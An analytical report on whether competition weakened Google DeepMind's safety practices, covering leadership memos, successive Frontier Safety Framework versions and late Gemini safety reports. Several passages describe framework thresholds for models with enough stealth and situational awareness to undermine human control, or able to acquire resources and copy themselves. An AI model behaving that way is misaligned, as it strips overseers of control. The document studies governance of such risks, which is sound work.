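Brin's next known memo came in April 2026. The Information, a technology news site, reported that he had written to GDM's engineers and researchers about the coding gap between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. TechRadar's *We must urgently bridge the gap* quoted his call to close it "to win the final sprint". The gap was in "agentic execution", a model's ability to carry out a long task by itself. Brin wanted Google's models to become the primary developers of the company's code.

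Brin was also no longer just recommending things, and wrote that every Gemini engineer "must be forced" to use Google's internal agents for complex tasks, according to The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic*. An agent here is a model that plans and carries out several steps of work, such as finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix.

Google backed the memo by forming a "strike team" for coding under Sebastian Borgeaud, who had led the pre-training of Gemini models (the first and largest stage of their training). Brin and Kavukcuoglu both took part. According to Penchan's summary of the reporting, GDM's own assessment had found Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, better than Gemini at coding. Google also ranked teams by how much they used Jetski, an internal coding tool. A Google spokesperson told The Information that staff were adopting the tools enthusiastically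 and that the tools were speeding up the development of Google's models.

There is very strong evidence that competition was the cause here, because Brin named the gap and Google built a team to close it. The connection with safety is much weaker. Brin was telling engineers which tools to use, and a company can make its engineers use coding agents without dropping any safety tests.

There are still two reasons for concern. First, a model that works on Google's own code can do damage before any customer sees it, so the power to delay a public launch doesn't cover the whole risk. Second, The Verge understood Brin to see better coding as a step towards AI that improves itself, the same "takeoff" he had described in 2025. Cai's source said Brin was pushing resources to areas including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human intervention. Google is short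 of AI chips, so more for one area means less for another. The source didn't say which area got less.

The word "safety" is missing from the parts of Brin's April memo that have circulated, but those parts are too incomplete to show whether the memo discussed it. They are fragments, mostly reported second-hand, and even the best-known sentence exists in two versions, one with "bridge the gap" and the other with "close the gap". Brin may have written about human oversight in a passage that did not leak. That seems unlikely, but unlike the 2025 memo, the April fragments can't settle the question.

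### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, when Gemini 3.5 Pro was already late, Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu each wrote to staff about a change in GDM's leadership. Google published Pichai's and Hassabis's messages on its blog in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, and Axios quoted Kavukcuoglu's.

Hassabis stopped running GDM day to day. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president. Pichai put him in charge of Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai. He does not have the title of chief executive that Hassabis held (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

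Accounts differ on why Hassabis stepped aside. He wrote that AGI felt close at hand and that he wanted time for "the big picture". *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had pushed him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. The Financial Times spoke to a dozen people and reported that executives had become frustrated with him, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*. These accounts are compatible, because a leader who no longer enjoys running a product race may well frustrate colleagues who want to win it.

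Alphabet did not explain the reason for the changes, Cai reported that day. The chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced his departure at the same time, but a spokesperson told Axios that his departure and the changes were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Pichai almost certainly wanted the new arrangement to speed up the work. "We have to accelerate all this work," he wrote in his message to staff, and he told them to continue to move fast.

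Neither of the published messages contains the word "safety". Hassabis came closest to mentioning it when he wrote that it was critical to "get the next steps right" so that AGI goes well for humanity. Kavukcuoglu wrote that GDM's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. He also wrote that his main concern was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap, and that the lab must work with "absolute intention and velocity".

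Hassabis took on the work of thinking about how AGI might go wrong, while Kavukcuoglu took charge of shipping models. Pichai presented this split as a way to do both jobs well, and he may be right. Hassabis now has more time to persuade governments and other laboratories, which may do more good than working on Gemini launches if the danger comes from the race itself.

The drawback for Hassabis is that he no longer decides when a model is ready. As chief executive of Google DeepMind, he could in principle hold one back and defend the delay to Pichai. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu now has the final say on major decisions at the laboratory. Hassabis will advise and have few direct reports. The published messages don't give him a veto over releases as chair, or cover what happens if he thinks a model is too dangerous to release and Kavukcuoglu disagrees.

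Nothing of substance may have changed in August. Cai's sources said that Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023, and that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. If Hassabis had been slowing Gemini down, by their account he stopped long before he gave up the title.

An earlier Reuters investigation found that Demis Hassabis, the head of GDM, had worked against some efforts that could have brought Alphabet new revenue or a better position in the AI race. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. Opposing a commercial project is very different from delaying a dangerous model, but the finding shows that he could say no to Google and keep his job.

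Kavukcuoglu is in a weaker position to do so. He leads both the research and the products built on it, his superior has asked for speed, and managers in Google's cloud business expect him to be easier to deal with than his predecessor. He and Hassabis told staff that several nontechnical teams would move out of GDM and into Google's corporate structure. Cai's sources didn't identify the teams, so we don't know whether any of them helped review launches. Google told Nolan that GDM would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy, but research autonomy protects scientists' choice of what to study and doesn't include a right to hold back a product.

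Kavukcuoglu's actions since then are more reassuring than his memo. When Google presented Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, it held back the model, its best, from most customers, even though it was in a hurry to recover its position. *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a Slovenian report based on Agence France-Presse, relayed his explanation that deploying such advanced capabilities safely required a gradual approach. Google would voluntarily give the US government access first and collect feedback from testers before opening the model to the wider public.

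It did so when caution was easier, however, because a rival had acted first and the government was paying attention. Anthropic had already limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Pichai had signed a set of voluntary safety commitments with Trump and other technology leaders the day before Google's announcement. Google would face a harder test if Kavukcuoglu considered a model unsafe while OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing theirs freely.

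### Intent and effect

All these documents are evidence of what Google's leaders wanted, but the way they became public probably skews the picture. Employees tend to leak memos that surprise or anger them, not routine instructions to finish safety tests before a launch, so the leaks probably make Google's leaders look more reckless than they are. The August messages have the opposite bias. Google chose to publish them, on a day when worried investors drove Alphabet's shares down about 4%, so they are unlikely to be candid.

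Brin wanted AI that improves itself, and in November 2026 Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities, as Business Standard reported. Brin's memo may not have caused this. Anthropic was ahead of Google in coding agents, and GDM would have had strong reasons to go the same way even if Brin had stayed retired.

Leaders' statements to staff also may not reflect what happened to safety testing. A leader can demand speed while testers carry on as before, and testing can get worse without anyone asking for that. Google's published promises are easier to check, because outsiders can compare them with what the company did.

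## What Google promised in writing

Since 2023 Google has accepted two sets of voluntary commitments brokered by governments, published four versions of its own policy on dangerous AI capabilities, and rewritten its general AI principles. Readers can compare these dated texts to see which promises Google strengthened, weakened or dropped, and when. The texts don't show whether staff followed the rules, and they explain a change only where Google gave a reason, which may be incomplete. A clean record of compliance may also mean only that the promises were vague enough to keep easily.

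### Promises made together with rivals

On 21 July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, Google and six other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to a list of safeguards with the Biden administration. EPIC's *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* lists eight commitments, including security testing before release and research into watermarks for AI-generated content. The most important one for Google's later record is public reporting. According to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023), the companies promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.

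The companies also pledged to let independent experts test their systems before release. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* noted that they may already have been following most of the commitments. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The commitments also set no deadline for the public reports, so a company could publish one three months after a launch and still claim to have kept its promise.

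The second set came from the AI summit in Seoul and appears in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dated 21 May 2024. The UK government announced 16 signatories, including companies from the US and China, and gave them until the next summit, in Paris in early 2025, to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper this is the strongest promise Google has made, because it covers development as well as release, but each company sets its own thresholds.

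*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes the Seoul commitment on openness. Companies must tell the public how they are carrying out their safety commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give the details to trusted bodies such as their home governments. Companies must also explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing their models, though a company could meet this commitment by explaining that no outsiders do.

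The exception for commercial information in the Seoul text let companies consider competition when deciding what to publish. A detailed report could help Google's rivals more when they are close behind, which gives Google a better excuse for leaving details out. But the exception doesn't obviously excuse publishing nothing, or publishing weeks after a launch, as critics later accused Google of doing with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

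Models of technology races support joint promises, since no signatory loses ground to the others by keeping them. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms sustain restraint more easily when they can monitor each other, and neither the White House nor the Seoul text created an inspector.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google published the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, traces the idea for such policies to a proposal METR made in 2023. Google DeepMind was the third frontier developer to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a team member at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The framework's first version cited Anthropic's and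 OpenAI's policies. In this case, its rivals' example may have pushed Google towards more safety work.

The latest edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1. Its rules for misuse work roughly like this:

1. GDM sets a threshold. Staff work out the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, and the minimum capabilities it would need. They call that minimum a Critical Capability Level (CCL). For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the CCL if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.
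2. Staff test each new frontier model before its first release outside Google. They set an alert threshold slightly below the CCL, so that a model that improves between tests doesn't pass the CCL unnoticed.
3. If a model crosses the alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the CCL, and GDM draws up a response plan. If the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply adjust the alert threshold.
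4. If the model reaches the CCL, GDM adds safeguards such as training it to refuse, monitoring its use and checking who its users are. Testers try to get around them. GDM then writes a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. An "appropriate governance function" accepts the argument before the model goes out.

Google DeepMind's other critical capability levels (CCLs) cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and models that speed up or automate AI research. For each CCL, the company also recommends a level of security from a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model and strip out its safeguards.

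The rules for the AI research thresholds also apply inside Google, to what GDM calls high-risk internal deployments. GDM gives automating machine learning research as an example. It published this version in April 2026, the same month Brin told engineers that they must use Google's internal agents. A written safety rule therefore applies to his push for AI that improves itself, if GDM judges the use risky enough.

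GDM does not clearly state who makes the decision in step 5. The first version named no deciding body. Version 2.0 gave three examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 removed those names, and version 3.1 doesn't restore them, though it adds a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes that section for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The councils may still exist and do the same work, but the published rules don't settle whether a council can overrule Kavukcuoglu. That question has mattered a good deal since August 2026, when he took over the final say on major decisions at GDM.

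The framework also contains no promise to publish test results for each model. If a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL) and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind "aims" to inform the appropriate government authorities. On its website, the company refers readers to separate safety reports and model cards for test results. A late model card may therefore break the White House or Seoul promises without breaking the framework.

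### Four versions in two years

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) in February, a week before the Paris summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted. The Seoul deadline explains that timing better than anything OpenAI was doing. Version 3.0 of the framework (2025) followed in September.

| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
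|---|---|---|---|---|
| When GDM tests | Aim: every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Regularly, and after an exceptional jump in capability | Before first external release, and after a material gain in capability | As in 3.0, with a narrower trigger for retesting and an exemption for low-risk releases |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Hold deployment or development, or add other protocols | The plan "may involve" a hold | No external release without an adequate safety case; no mention of a hold | No external release unless the remaining risk is acceptable; no mention of a hold |
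| Releases that need approval at a CCL | Depends on the level of protection | General public releases | All external, and large-scale internal ones for AI research | All external, and high-risk internal ones for AI research |
| Security for weapons and cyber CCLs | Levels defined but not assigned | RAND level 2 | RAND level 2 | "Level 2+" |
| Other developers | No condition | Google's adoption may depend on theirs | Their safeguards count in Google's decisions | As in 3.0 |

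Several of these changes made the rules stricter. Version 2.0 required a safety case for every CCL, but only before "general availability", which GDM defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. An experimental or preview model could reach users without a safety case. Version 3.0 extended this requirement to every external release.

In version 3.0, GDM would accept the risk of a model at a CCL "if, for example," it had met certain conditions, so the conditions were examples. GDM removed the words "for example" in version 3.1.

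Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels when it has enough stealth and awareness of its own situation that GDM can't rule out it seriously undermining human control. In version 3.0, GDM had called its thresholds for this danger illustrative and attached no rule for accepting the risk. The new "Level 2+" adds defences against insiders and well-funded criminals, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update a meaningful improvement but says the stealth threshold's definition is notably vague.

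The framework's coverage has also mostly widened. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique of the first version, counted seven CCLs in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. GDM has since added chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and AI that resists human control. In version 2.0, it removed the autonomy threshold, which covered models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves. GDM said the new section on loss of control covered most of that danger.

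Over the same two years, GDM removed many of the specifics, starting with the testing schedule. The 2024 schedule called for a new round of tests after a sixfold rise in effective compute, whether or not Google had a launch planned. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms and data. Version 3.1 ties the full assessment to the first external release. GDM still promises lighter checks during development, "as appropriate", so it may test just as often as before, but outsiders no longer have a number to compare its testing with.

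In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold for AI research by substantially accelerating AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, kept the word "substantially" but dropped this numerical example too. The change matters more now that Kavukcuoglu has credited self-improvement with Gemini's latest leap, because GDM alone decides whether the acceleration counts as substantial.

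In 2024 GDM wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the safeguards were ready. This was never an absolute promise to stop, because GDM could add protocols instead. In version 2.0 a response plan could include a hold, and from version 3.0 on GDM doesn't mention one.

For releases, the loss is smaller than it looks, because a model at a CCL still can't be released until the governance function approves. But version 3.1 lets GDM continue developing a model without adequate deployment safeguards, as long as it considers the security of the weights adequate. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks can't be kept below the threshold, unless one assumes that a model poses no intolerable risk while it is secured inside Google. Rohin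 Shah, one of the framework's main authors, has expressed doubts about firm commitments.

Competition could explain the vaguer wording, because a company that may need to launch quickly has reason to avoid fixed test dates and automatic stops. But GDM tightened some rules and loosened others in every revision, whether it was ahead of its competitors or behind them. It may also have changed some of the original rules because they worked badly, since it had two years of practice with a policy it had called exploratory from the start.

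The law may also explain the vaguer wording. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their obligations under California's SB-53 and the EU's AI Act, while GDM appears to rely on the framework itself. When a regulator can punish a company for breaking its own policy, the company's lawyers will prefer "as appropriate" to "every three months". That would make Google's promises vaguer even if it had no competitors.

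GDM has been open about weighing safety against speed. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) warned that safeguards might slow innovation and make capabilities less widely available, and called the right balance paramount. In version 3.1 of the framework, GDM decided against stronger security for models that greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because of the "costs to innovation". Neither passage mentions competitors, but slower innovation would make GDM lose ground to them.

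### Where rivals enter the rules

The first version of the framework contained no condition about other developers. Version 2.0 added that Google DeepMind's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Taken literally, this allowed Google to set the whole framework aside without breaking its word if OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory refused to adopt comparable rules. The clause was in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025, although there is no sign that anyone at Google invoked it.

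Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gave a non-commercial reason. It called security a "collective-action problem", because one developer's precautions achieve much less if the others don't take them. Securing a model's weights does little good if a thief can take equally capable ones from a careless competitor, or if anyone can download them for free. This is a reasonable argument for persuading others to adopt the same rules, but a weaker one for dropping one's own, since a partial defence may still stop some attackers.

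GDM removed the clause in version 3.0 but kept the point that such measures work best when the whole industry adopts them. It also added that, when judging whether a model that has reached a misuse CCL is safe enough to release, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, GDM reasons, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Version 3.1 keeps this sentence with one word changed.

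Suppose three equally capable models are public, attackers try all of them, and each model independently stops 99% of attackers. About 3% of attackers would then get help from at least one model. If Google's model stopped only 90%, that share would rise to about 12%. But if one rival's model stopped only half of the attackers, about 51% would get help with Google's rate at 99%, and about 55% with it at 90%. If the rival's model stopped nobody, Google's safeguards would make no difference to the total.

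The reasoning holds for a single launch but causes problems when every developer applies it. Once Google has relaxed its safeguards, the next company can compare itself with two weakly safeguarded models, and after that no developer has to account for the 55% in its safety case. The standard falls towards that of the least careful developer with a comparable model, and a company that tries to restore it on its own can show only a small benefit.

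The security rules have the same weakness. Google DeepMind recommends how much security to apply at each critical capability level (CCL), but it can judge less to be adequate if its protection matches what other laboratories apply to similar models. This means two laboratories with equally poor security could each cite the other as justification.

GDM has limited the rule. It weighs other models' safeguards alongside other considerations, such as how many people will have access. It doesn't list them as a consideration when judging deployment safeguards for models that speed up AI research or might escape control. Nothing in the framework allows GDM to accept more risk because a competitor has launched first, has a better model or is taking its customers. The rule concerns how poorly protected the rival's model is, which would matter to an attacker whether or not Google had any money at stake.

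Still, the rule relaxes Google's obligations most when Google is behind. The first company to reach a dangerous capability has no comparable public model to cite, while one that arrives three months later may have two. The draft by Stafford and colleagues describes a similar danger, in which a capable follower takes the larger risks, but here the follower needn't be desperate and only has to apply the published rules. Confirming whether Google has ever done so would require reading a safety case that relied on the weakness of a rival's safeguards.

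In February 2026, Anthropic made its Responsible Scaling Policy depend more directly on its competitors' progress. It rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

### Weapons, surveillance and the Pentagon

On 4 February 2025, the day GDM published version 2.0, Google also rewrote its AI Principles, the company-wide rules that the framework is meant to serve. Since 2018 the principles had listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The new principles have no such list. Google instead promised to use human oversight and due diligence, and to respect widely accepted principles of international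 law and human rights.

Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, gave the reason in a blog post that day. They wrote that there was a global competition to lead in AI as geopolitics grew more complex, and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

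Hassabis and Manyika described a competition between countries. ChatGPT's success gave Google a reason to fear OpenAI, but both companies are American and would be on the same side in that contest. If Hassabis and Manyika's explanation is complete, Google would probably have made the change even if it had been far ahead in chatbots, as long as China was catching up with the United States.

Google's explanation may be incomplete. The argument about democracies can justify making weapons for an elected government, but it is a much weaker justification for dropping the promise on surveillance, which had only ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. The new principles also don't restrict military work to democracies. OpenAI had removed its own blanket ban on military use in January 2024, so by February 2025 Google's list of prohibited uses put it at a disadvantage in bidding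 for defence work. Google therefore had a commercial reason for the same change, but didn't need to mention it because it could cite the geopolitical one.

In April 2026 Google reached an agreement with the Pentagon on classified use of Gemini. On a narrow reading, the agreement might not have broken the 2018 pledge. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so its principal purpose is not to injure anyone, and the old principles allowed military work in areas such as cybersecurity and training. But a general-purpose model can help choose targets or sift through intercepted messages. If the old list had still been in place, staff could have objected to particular uses by pointing to a published rule.

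The Frontier Safety Framework doesn't fill that gap, because GDM defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model to cause harm and sets no threshold for what a government customer deliberately does with Gemini. Outsiders also have almost no way to check classified uses against Google's promises.

Google was interested in defence work before its race with OpenAI began, so that race doesn't fully explain the Pentagon agreement. Google won a share of the Pentagon's large cloud computing contract in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out, and had been preparing its bid since the year before. Rivalry with OpenAI and Anthropic may have affected how soon Google brought Gemini into classified work and what terms it accepted.

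## Gemini releases and their safety reports

Google DeepMind's framework ties its main tests and approvals to a model's release, and Google has pledged to governments that it will report the results. Outsiders can therefore check both the framework and the pledges against the release record. The reporting lag is the time between the day people outside Google could first use a model and the day Google published a safety document for it.

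Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index on the laboratory's website, lists when most of the documents were last updated. A card dated to launch day was therefore published on time, but one dated months later may have been published late or only revised then.

| Model | First release | Days since previous | Safety document | Lag in days | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
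| Bard | 21 March 2023 | – | – | – | Trusted testers, from February |
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | 260 | Technical report, same day | 0 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 (limited preview) | 71 | Technical report, same day | 0 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 (experimental) | 300 | Card, by 15 April 2025 | At most 125 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 (experimental) | 104 | Card, 16 April 2025 | 22 | None by UK AISI |
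| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 | Card, same day; FSF report, November | 0 for the card | UK AISI and private firms, according to Google |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 | Card, same day | 0 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (vetted partners) | 223 | Card, by 13 October; safety report, October | At most 13 for the card | Covered in the safety report |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 (announced) | 28 | – | – | – |
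| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | 15 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 6 | – | – | – |

A dash means that the entry is unknown or doesn't apply. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had given earlier generations of Gemini to UK AISI, the British government's testing body, but they didn't date those tests.

### How much faster the releases came

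Google has sped up its releases, but until this autumn the change was modest. Between Bard and Argon, long gaps between releases alternated with short ones, because Google took most of a year to produce each new generation and then released an improved version within about three and a half months. The interval between generations fell from 371 days (Gemini 1.0 to 2.0) to 342 (2.0 to 3) and then 316 (3 to 4), a drop of 15% in all.

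Google then introduced four Gemini 4 models in 49 days. It announced Argon on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) presented the second model on 28 October, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) presented the third on 12 November. Neon followed on 18 November. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, it replaced Argon, the flagship Google had announced seven weeks earlier.

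The table exaggerates this burst because it leaves out most of the smaller models from earlier generations. Google offers Carbon for the hardest projects, Hydrogen for quick everyday work, and Neon for the jobs in between.

Google had already started releasing those smaller models faster. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) covered the releases from May to September. According to the dates on their cards, the four models came out 63, 23 and 20 days apart. The index lists 16 Gemini cards dated 2026 by early November, compared with 10 dated 2025. This comparison is rough because updates move some older cards into later years.

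Competition can't fully explain why Flash releases sped up while Google released no new flagship model for seven months. Google was furthest behind OpenAI and Anthropic in flagship models, so pressure from rivals alone should have sped those up first. Flash models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can try different approaches at once. They also suited Google's customers. Outside developers' use of Google's models rose from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens (pieces of words) a minute in one quarter, while computing power remained scarce.

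### Two product failures in 2024

On 22 February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. The generator had, for example, drawn German soldiers of the Second World War as people of colour. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained that Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. It had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

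In May 2024 Google released AI Overviews to all its US search users. The summaries soon included advice to use glue to keep cheese on pizza, taken from an old Reddit joke, and to eat small rocks every day, taken from a satirical article. Google kept the feature running and announced more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on the use of satire and user posts.

A safeguard in Gemini's image generator didn't work as intended, and AI Overviews lacked a safeguard it needed. Google launched both products while trying to catch up with OpenAI, and more testing before launch would probably have caught both faults. But companies also misjudge products when they aren't in a hurry, so competition may not have caused these faults. Neither episode involved tests for dangerous capabilities.

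### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The case against Google's frontier safety reporting rests mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available to everyone for free on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety results with it.

On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn of Fortune that Google had tested the model before release, including with "assurance evaluations". Google did not answer their question about whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had received the model. The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because it was an "experimental" release.

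Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, described it as six pages long. The card did not mention outside testing, according to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI.

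On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. According to TIME, the document concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level. Google also mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

In June, Google published the full technical report on the model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and claimed that the 2.5 models were much more helpful than their predecessors while maintaining their safety scores. We would expect this result if Google had acted on Sergey Brin's complaint about "nanny products" only by correcting over-refusal, but Google chose and graded the tests itself.

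### Google's defence

Doshi argued that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback, improves the model and publishes the card when the finished version launches. She said Google had already run the safety tests. If so, the missing card did not make users less safe during those 22 days.

The release was broad, though. Within days Google had extended the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and said in a post on X that it wanted the model in more hands "asap".

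Google's policy was consistent with her argument, because the version of the framework in force at the time didn't require a safety case for experimental releases. Google can also release a model without ever publishing a card for it, if the model never gets past the experimental stage. Google DeepMind's index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

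Google's second argument was that it would publish its more complete safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, took this to mean that Google might stop reporting separately on versions it had trained further for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity. He objected that such versions can behave very differently from the original model.

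Bankston also noted that the six-page card lacked the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving dangerous help. He suspected that Google hadn't finished its tests, but said it might have finished them and chosen to delay publishing the results. Google's statement of 2 April contradicts his suspicion that the tests were unfinished, but no outsider can verify the statement.

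### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused GDM of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories included a former defence secretary, Des Browne, and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust", as Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, and made three demands:

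- Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish safety reports on a set timetable for every future release.
- It should name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, and say exactly when they did so.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments. It has a reasonable case on the late model card, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing one. PauseAI itself accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of the commitment to assess risks before deployment.

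Google's refusal to say who had tested the model is harder to excuse, since a single sentence would have met its Seoul promise to explain the role of outsiders. PauseAI called the refusal an explicit violation, which seems right. The refusal is also hard to blame on competition, because OpenAI would have gained nothing useful from learning whether a British agency had tested Gemini. Embarrassment is a likelier motive than a wish to keep secrets from rivals.

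When TIME asked about the letter, Google said that it had shared the model with UK AISI and three private testing organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It emerged only then that UK AISI had received the model after its release on 25 March. This is the critics' strongest point, because although a late report can still describe tests that Google finished in time, tests that start after the release can't affect the decision to release.

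In Google's defence, the Seoul text calls for companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so it doesn't strictly require a government test before launch. TIME also gave no dates for the work by Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis, so they may have had the model earlier. Neither point explains why Google launched the model before UK AISI could examine it.

A more basic objection is that public launch may be the wrong moment to focus on, since some dangers begin when staff use a model inside the company. A report on launch day comes too late for those dangers, but that supports testing earlier and doesn't help Google's case. The risk of misuse by outsiders, such as using the model to help with a cyberattack, begins at launch.

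Nobody has shown that the late report or the late outside test caused any harm.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in the same months

| Release (2025) | Reporting lag |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research, February | 22 days |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | Same day |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | 22 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1, April | No report planned |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini, 16 April | Same day |

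OpenAI's report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up its findings, was exactly as late as Google's card. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not a frontier model. But it published its report on o3 and o4-mini, its strongest models at the time, on the day it released them, the same day Google's card appeared.

Google's delay was therefore about as long as OpenAI's worst, and its record was clearly worse than Anthropic's. Elon Musk's xAI still had no safety report for Grok 4 in late August, weeks after releasing the model. The director of PauseAI's British branch told TIME that the group had singled out Google partly because DeepMind is based in London, so the letter isn't evidence that Google was the worst offender.

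Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same competition with far less money and were still able to publish safety reports on time, so competition didn't force Google to publish late. It may still have made delay more tempting, especially after a rival had also published late a month earlier without being penalized.

Politics is another possible cause. Nolan and Kahn pointed out that the Trump administration had promised lighter regulation, and that Vice President JD Vance had argued in Paris for putting growth before safety. A company that no longer expects to be punished for breaking a pledge may be slower to keep it, whether or not it faces competition.

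Publicity seems to have had some effect. The index dates the cards for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.0 Flash to 10 and 15 April 2025, in the week after Fortune's first article, and the 2.5 Pro card followed on 16 April. If the 2.0 Flash card was first published on 15 April, rather than updated then, it was 125 days late, a much longer delay than the one that led to the letter.

### Reporting since Gemini 3

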